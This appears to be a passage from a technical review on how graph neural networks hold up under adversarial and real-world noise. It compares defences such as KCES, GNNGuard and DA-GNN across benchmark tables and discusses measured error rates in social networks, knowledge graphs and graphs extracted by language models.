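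Against Metattack, which alters up to 25% of the edges before training, a GCN's accuracy on Cora is 53.1% without KCES and 83.0% with it, nearly the same as on the clean graph. But Metattack predates KCES and was not designed to choose edges with low KCES scores. An adaptive attacker would look for such edges and might find many harmful ones. On ogbn-arxiv, an attack designed for large graphs lowered accuracy with KCES from 69.3% to 58.6% by changing 10% of the edges.

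Results on Flickr, a social network, are harder to interpret. A GCN scored 56.2% on the clean graph and 62.8% after random edge changes, while KCES scored 76.3% on the clean graph. Jia and colleagues suggest that the original graph contains many harmful edges. If so, a model that doesn't use the edges might do about as well as KCES, but the paper doesn't test one.

Another pruning method illustrates how a small drop in accuracy can mislead. Wang (2025), in *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses*, trains a GNN, links nodes that are close in its hidden layer, and compares this new graph with the original to find edges that look unstable. Wang deletes the 20% with the highest scores and then adds edges between papers of different classes. The results are for a GCN on Citeseer:

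| Edges added | Original graph | Pruned graph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 66.2% |
| 5% | 67.6% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| 14.9% | 66.2% | 66.3% |

Accuracy on the pruned graph hardly changes, but it is lower than on the original graph under every attack except the strongest, where it is higher by one test paper in 1,000. Wang reports the best test accuracy over 200 rounds of training, which makes differences this small meaningless. The attack is also not adaptive to the pruning, because it uses the GCN trained on the original graph.

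### When nobody is choosing the noise

Many users have graphs with accidental errors and no attacker, so they may reasonably not care that an adaptive attack breaks a defence. Random edges aren't chosen to link pairs of papers that pass a filter, or to concentrate on the hubs that defeat SVD-GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues also accept that non-adaptive attacks matter in practice, because a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model.

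But a defence that isn't needed against an attacker still has to improve on a plain GCN under random noise. Ngo and colleagues tested this on a few models by making random edge changes at each target. The table shows the share of targets misclassified under evasion, with one change first and five changes second:

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 13.2% / 30.4% | 14.0% / 36.0% | 10.3% / 15.1% |
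| GraphSAGE | 16.0% / 37.6% | 18.8% / 35.1% | 8.5% / 13.1% |
| GNNGuard | 5.1% / 17.3% | 5.6% / 12.7% | 7.2% / 11.5% |
| GARNET | 13.7% / 40.1% | 15.3% / 45.3% | 11.5% / 26.1% |
| GRAND | 27.3% / 45.5% | 34.7% / 56.1% | 28.8% / 34.7% |

GNNGuard helps in every case, as its mechanism suggests. GRAND, one of the two defences that kept some advantage under adaptive attack, does much worse than a plain GCN, possibly because it averages over wide neighbourhoods. So neither good nor bad results against attackers reliably predict how a defence handles random noise. These tests are harsher than noise spread over the whole graph, because every change affects a target directly and a fifth of the targets are nodes whose predictions were already the least secure.

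Jia and colleagues spread random additions and deletions over the graph before training, changing up to 25% of the edges. The next table shows accuracy on the clean graph and then on the noisy one:

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83.7% / 77.6% | 72.5% / 70.4% | 85.7% / 84.1% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 82.7% / 77.4% | 73.0% / 71.2% | 86.2% / 84.3% |
| SVD-GCN | 78.2% / 78.9% | 69.6% / 67.6% | 84.5% / 82.6% |
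| ProGNN | 85.2% / 79.6% | 71.7% / 72.4% | 85.2% / 84.3% |
| GNNGuard | 78.9% / 77.1% | 71.0% / 72.7% | 84.5% / 83.9% |
| RobustGCN | 82.9% / 74.6% | 72.0% / 67.1% | 84.7% / 83.8% |
| KCES | 84.0% / 79.7% | 73.0% / 72.8% | 86.2% / 85.8% |

On the noisy graphs, the best defence beats the plain GCN by only about two points, because random noise at this level does limited damage. KCES leads on all three datasets, but its designers ran the comparison and used validation data to choose what share of edges to delete. If they repeated that choice for each noisy graph, KCES could adapt to the amount of noise.

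GNNGuard looks less impressive here than in the tests by Ngo and colleagues. On Cora it loses only 1.8 points when noise is added, compared with 6.1 for the GCN, but it starts nearly five points lower and still ends slightly behind. It would therefore help on Cora only if the graph were noisier.

The same comparison includes SVD-GCN, the defence that adaptive attacks broke most completely. On Cora, without noise, it is 5.5 points behind the GCN, but at the 25% level it is 1.3 points ahead. If the gap closes steadily, SVD-GCN overtakes the GCN when random changes affect about 20% of the edges. On Citeseer and Pubmed it is still behind at 25%, so even without an attacker, a user would need to know roughly how noisy the graph is before choosing it.

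## Noise found in real graphs

Measured error rates in real graphs run from about 1% of edges to perhaps half, roughly the range covered by tests with random noise. Real errors differ from random ones mainly in how they are arranged. One mistake often causes several others, and many false nodes and edges resemble genuine ones.

### Measured error rates

Fake accounts on social networks are probably the closest real counterpart to noise nodes. Meta (2026) estimates they made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. According to Social Media Today, the company's estimate was 3% of monthly users in early 2025, after a long time at 5%. A 5% share corresponds to an inflation ratio of about $r=0.05$, half the highest level in most tests with injected nodes. These estimates cover accounts, not friendships, so they don't give a contamination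 fraction $f$.

Some of these accounts are less like noise than the name suggests. The definition in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers both spam accounts and personal profiles that people make for a business or a pet. A pet's profile probably has edges to its owner's friends, and those edges carry real information. Malicious accounts may be highly organised. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describe an Iranian network of "creator" accounts, such as fake political scientists, and "amplifier" accounts that spread the creators' messages. The edges of such a network are unlikely to be spread evenly over Facebook.

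More direct estimates exist for knowledge graphs, in which each edge states a fact, such as that Boston is in the USA. The share of false edges is roughly $f$. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) gives an estimated accuracy of 99% for Freebase and over 95% for YAGO2, which draws on structured parts of Wikipedia. Graphs built from free text are much noisier. NELL, a system that extracted facts from web pages, had a mean average precision below 50% after about 1,000 rounds of extraction, according to *CoDEx* (2020). That score measures how well a system ranks its facts, so it only roughly indicates the share of false facts.

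In *Robustness of Graph Self-Supervised Learning to Real-World Noise*, Kabal, Harzallah and colleagues (2026) built a graph from biomedical abstracts and had a large language model check each edge against its source sentence. The check removed 24% of the edges, reducing the number from 34,322 to 25,932. If the checker made no errors, the edge-noise ratio was about $p=0.32$.

### What errors in extracted graphs look like

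Cai and O'Connor (2025), in *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses*, compared extracted graphs with a known correct answer. Their sources were 15 printed registers of elite society, which list people and the clubs they belonged to. They scanned the registers with four text-recognition systems and extracted the memberships with seven language models, then classified a sample of 280 false edges from each of three registers:

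| Error | Denver | Tennessee | Rhodesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled or partly wrong name | 73% | 26% | 23% |
| Two names merged into one | 19% | 0% | 18% |
| Something else in the text, mistaken for a person or club | 4% | 21% | 29% |
| Invented name | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Edge to the wrong existing node | 4% | 49% | 28% |

Only the errors in the last row are spurious edges between existing nodes. The other errors create new nodes, so between 51% and 96% of the false edges lead to a noise node. Few of the new nodes are entirely invented. Most are distorted copies of real nodes or real names in the wrong role, and features computed from their text would be plausible.

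The number of noise nodes depends heavily on the extraction model. Claude Sonnet's node count was within 6% of the true count on every register shown, while the small Llama 3 model's was 15% to 123% too high. Both models are from 2024, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. The node count understates the noise, because real nodes that the model missed offset some of the false ones.

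These errors break a graph into pieces. If a model misspells a club's name for one member, that member's edge leads to a new club with nobody else in it. On average, the best extractions had 47% more disconnected pieces than the true graphs, and the worst had 270% more. Random noise nodes usually do the opposite, since a node with four random edges tends to join separate pieces.

Cai and O'Connor tested whether simulated errors affect graph statistics the same way real errors do. The most common error models didn't reproduce even the general direction of the bias. Models tailored to the observed mistakes matched the direction better but overestimated the size of the bias at least fourfold. The study measured properties such as density and clustering but didn't train a GNN, so it doesn't show how much a GNN's accuracy loss under simulated noise differs from its loss under real noise.

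### A GNN on a noisy graph and a clean one

Kabal and colleagues trained GNNs and compared their text-built graph with an expert-curated medical graph that contains the same 1,040 test terms, each belonging to one of eight types. The text-built graph has generic hubs such as "study", duplicates such as "conventional lipid extraction technique" and "traditional method of lipid extraction", and nodes that aren't medical concepts, such as "63 year".

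The models trained without labels, on a substitute task. One task was to reconstruct each node's features, which came from a language model's representation of its text. Another was to reconstruct the type of relation on each edge. A third, contrastive learning, trains a model to recognise two altered versions of the same node as a match and to separate it from other nodes. The table gives the best accuracy for each task in assigning terms to types:

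| Training task | Curated graph | Text-built graph | Suspect edges removed | Extra links added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct features | 54.8% | 53.6% | 53.5% | 54.1% |
| Reconstruct relations | 55.8% | 30.4% | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| Contrastive | 38.4% | 40.3% | 32.7% | 43.9% |

Using the text representations alone, without any graph, gave 46.3%. Training on relations was therefore the best choice on the curated graph and much worse than ignoring the edges on the noisy one. (The two 39.5% entries also have identical F1 and precision scores, so one may be a copying error.)

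Noise seems to have almost no effect on accuracy when models are trained on features. Compared with the text-only answers, training switched about 40% of the terms between right and wrong on the curated graph, but only about 20% on the noisy graph. The model seems to have stayed accurate on the noisy graph partly by staying closer to the text, much as a model that ignores edges would.

Removing suspect edges did not help this model and made contrastive training worse. The text-built graph already had only 1.85 edges per node, against 13.6 in the curated graph, and the removal broke up its largest connected component further. Adding links that follow from the wording of the terms, such as "stem cell therapy is a cell therapy", helped all three tasks. Because the graphs also differ in density, false edges alone can't explain the 25-point drop for relation training. Missing edges and less orderly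 relation types probably account for much of it.

### Wrong links between similar items

Many datasets come without edges, so users build a graph by linking each item to its $k$ most similar items. *Mitigating the Impact of Noisy Edges on Graph-Based Algorithms* (Wang and Zhuang, 2024) gives two reasons this produces wrong links. A single value of $k$ can't suit both crowded and sparse parts of the data, and no distance measure captures similarity perfectly. There is usually no correct graph to compare with, so the error rate is unknown.

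Their experiments used spectral clustering, which isn't a GNN method, to group images of handwritten digits. Linking each image to its ten nearest neighbours gave 64.3% accuracy on one dataset. Clustering only the 2,000 images least sensitive to changes in the graph, then assigning the rest to the nearest group, raised accuracy to 78.9%. Pruning suspect edges instead gave at most 70.7%. On a second dataset, pruning raised accuracy by less than 1.5 points, possibly because it also removed useful edges.

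A wrong link in such a graph joins two items with similar features, such as a 4 and a 9 that look alike. Filters that target dissimilar neighbours, such as Jaccard-GCN and GNNGuard, would miss it.

### Real nodes from outside the known classes

A graph can also contain genuine nodes that don't belong to any class the model was trained to predict. Song and Wang (2022) call these nodes out-of-distribution. In *Learning on Graphs with Out-of-Distribution Nodes*, they give the example of a program that collects papers on artificial intelligence by following citations and also picks up papers on neuroscience and mathematics.

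To imitate this, they took standard datasets and treated some classes as unknown. Nodes from these classes, the outsiders, made up about half of each graph. A GCN trained on 20 labelled nodes from each remaining class, with the outsiders present but unlabelled. Song and Wang then kept all the edges between insiders and outsiders, removed a random half of them, or removed them all. The table shows accuracy on the insiders with all these edges kept, and the change in percentage points after each removal, averaged over nine runs:

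| Dataset | Accuracy, all kept | Change, half removed | Change, all removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Computers | 81.2% | +0.3 | +2.0 |
| Cora | 92.0% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Coauthor CS | 92.8% | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Amazon Photo | 97.0% | 0.0 | +0.2 |

Removing every such edge raised accuracy by 2 points on Amazon Computers, a network of products, and by 0.7 points or less on the other graphs. Song and Wang give no standard deviations for these results, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. Cora's accuracy is higher than usual because only four of its seven classes remain.

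One outsider for every insider corresponds to $r\approx1$, ten times the usual limit for noise nodes. The outsiders do little harm partly because they mostly link to each other. Cora's homophily is 0.81, so at most 19% of its edges can cross between known and unknown classes. If insiders and outsiders have similar degrees, outsiders make up at most about 19% of an insider's neighbours. At the same $r$, random noise nodes with four edges each, all attached to original nodes, would make up 51% of an original node's neighbours.

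The outsiders' features are also coherent, since the words in a neuroscience paper, for example, belong together. The AI papers that cite that paper may well share a subject, so an edge to an outsider can help the model classify an insider, while an edge to a noise node gives no information about the insider's class.

This structure also makes outsiders easier to find. Song and Wang scored each node by how uncertain the model was about its class. On Cora, a random outsider scored higher than a random insider 89% of the time with a GCN, and 72% of the time with a model that ignored edges. Averaging over neighbours helps because the outsiders are clustered together, so it should help much less with noise nodes scattered among real papers.

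Their own model, OODGAT, estimates how likely each node is to be an outsider and gives more attention to neighbours with similar estimates. It reached 86.6% on Amazon Computers but was within about half a point of the GCN on Cora, Coauthor CS and Amazon Photo. With the edges to outsiders removed, the GCN still reached only 83.2% on Amazon Computers, so much of OODGAT's gain there probably comes from something other than blocking outsiders.

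### When a false feature leads to false edges and a false label

Standard tests corrupt features, edges and labels independently. In *Training Robust Graph Neural Networks by Modeling Noise Dependencies*, Yoon and colleagues (2025) argue that in real graphs, an error in one often causes errors in the others. For example, when an AI-written fake paper has a plausible but false abstract, real papers cite it because it looks relevant, and a program that assigns subjects from text and citations then mislabels papers around it. Similarly, in cell biology, measurement errors in gene activity can affect both which cells a graph links and which type each cell is assigned.

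They write the process as

$$P(X,A,Y\mid\epsilon,Z_A,Z_Y)=P(X\mid\epsilon,Z_Y)\,P(A\mid X,\epsilon,Z_A)\,P(Y\mid X,A,Z_Y)$$

Here $X$, $A$ and $Y$ are the observed features, edges and labels, $Z_A$ and $Z_Y$ are the true edges and labels, and $\epsilon$ is the source of the noise. The observed edges depend on the observed features, and the observed labels depend on both the observed features and the observed edges. Under independent noise, these dependencies are absent.

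To generate the noise, they first choose 10%, 30% or 50% of the nodes and replace each one's words with about the same number of random words. They link each chosen node to the nodes whose features are most similar to its new ones. Any training or validation node with false features or edges then gets a new label, drawn at random in proportion to the classes of its neighbours. Finally, they add some edges between random pairs. The table gives accuracy for models designed to resist different kinds of noise, including the paper's own, DA-GNN:

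| Model | Designed for | Cora, clean | 10% | 30% | 50% | Amazon Photo, clean | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirGNN | False features | 85.0% | 79.7% | 71.5% | 56.2% | 93.5% | 57.8% |
| ProGNN | False edges | 85.3% | 79.6% | 74.5% | 66.4% | 90.1% | 48.9% |
| EvenNet | False edges | 86.2% | 80.7% | 65.2% | 47.1% | 94.5% | 84.6% |
| RTGNN | False labels | 86.1% | 81.8% | 72.6% | 60.9% | 91.3% | 79.2% |
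| DA-GNN | Dependent noise | 86.2% | 82.9% | 78.2% | 69.7% | 94.8% | 87.6% |

EvenNet does worst on Cora and second best on Amazon Photo, so the ranking depends on the graph. The comparison doesn't include a plain GCN, so it is unclear whether all of these defences help.

It is harder to determine how much of the loss comes from the dependence itself. A version of DA-GNN that assumes independent noise fell from 84.6% to 55.2% on Cora at the 50% level, a loss of 29 points compared with 17 for the full model. On Citeseer the losses were 28 and 18 points. But the simpler version also uses less information to infer the true edges, which could explain part of the gap. Combining AirGNN with RSGNN, a defence against false edges, reached 68.8% on Cora, less than a point below DA-GNN, even though neither method models the chain.

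DA-GNN does about as well as the other models or better when In and colleagues test it on independent noise, including all three types at once. But the same percentage of noise doesn't do the same amount of damage in the dependent and independent settings. With dependent noise, a relabelled Cora paper draws its label from neighbours that mostly share its true class, so it often keeps the correct label, whereas uniform label noise would usually give it a wrong one.

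Two further datasets, Auto and Garden, use real Amazon products and reviews, with edges between products that the same person bought. To simulate fraud, In and colleagues add a hundred fake users who each post ten reviews copied from other products. If every pair of products reviewed by the same fake user becomes linked, each user adds 45 false edges among ten products. The total is 4,500, about a third of the number of edges in Auto. They then keep five correct labels per category and use a GCN trained on those labels to label the rest of the training set.

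Across the 11 models tested, accuracy fell by 13 to 19 points on Auto and by 6 to 12 on Garden. Some of this loss would occur without any fraud, because a GCN with five labels per category also makes mistakes on a clean graph. On Garden, eight of the models predicted missing edges almost as well with the noise as without it, which suggests that the false labels caused most of the accuracy loss there.

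### How well random noise imitates real errors

Random injection can roughly match the amount of noise in real graphs. Edge-noise ratios between 0.1 and 1 cover most of the range measured in graphs built from text, and $r=0.05$ is a reasonable level for fake accounts. Random injection also reproduces the basic mechanism, in which false neighbours dilute the evidence from genuine ones.

Randomly injected noise misses the correlation between errors in real graphs. In graphs that language models extract from documents, one wrong entity can make several attached facts wrong, as Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* They simulated reviewers with a limited budget for checking such graphs. Checking entities in order of error rate times number of attached facts left about 4 to 5 percentage points more errors than planning the checks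 jointly. Laboratory screens for protein interactions can have a similar problem, since one protein that sticks to many others produces a group of false positives.

Correlation between errors changes the damage even when $f$ stays the same. Suppose every node has five neighbours and 20% of all neighbours are false. If the errors are independent, about 6% of nodes have a majority of false neighbours. If the errors are concentrated so that a fifth of the nodes have only false neighbours, 20% do. When 60% of neighbours are false, independent errors affect more nodes than concentrated ones, 68% compared with 60%. Tests that add noise at random may therefore understate the harm from light noise and overstate the harm from heavy noise.

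The harm false nodes do also depends on how they cluster, which random attachment does not reproduce. Song and Wang's outsiders linked mostly to one another and did little harm, but a group of fake accounts that all link to the same few people could do a lot.

Random noise is usually too easy to recognise. Real errors include misspelled duplicates, copied reviews and links between look-alikes. A filter that deletes dissimilar neighbours can miss all of these, although some are less harmful because they are so similar, as with injected nodes that resemble their neighbours. A more realistic test could replace some real nodes with two near-copies each and divide the original node's edges between the copies, which would reproduce both the extra nodes and the fragmentation that Cai and O'Connor measured.
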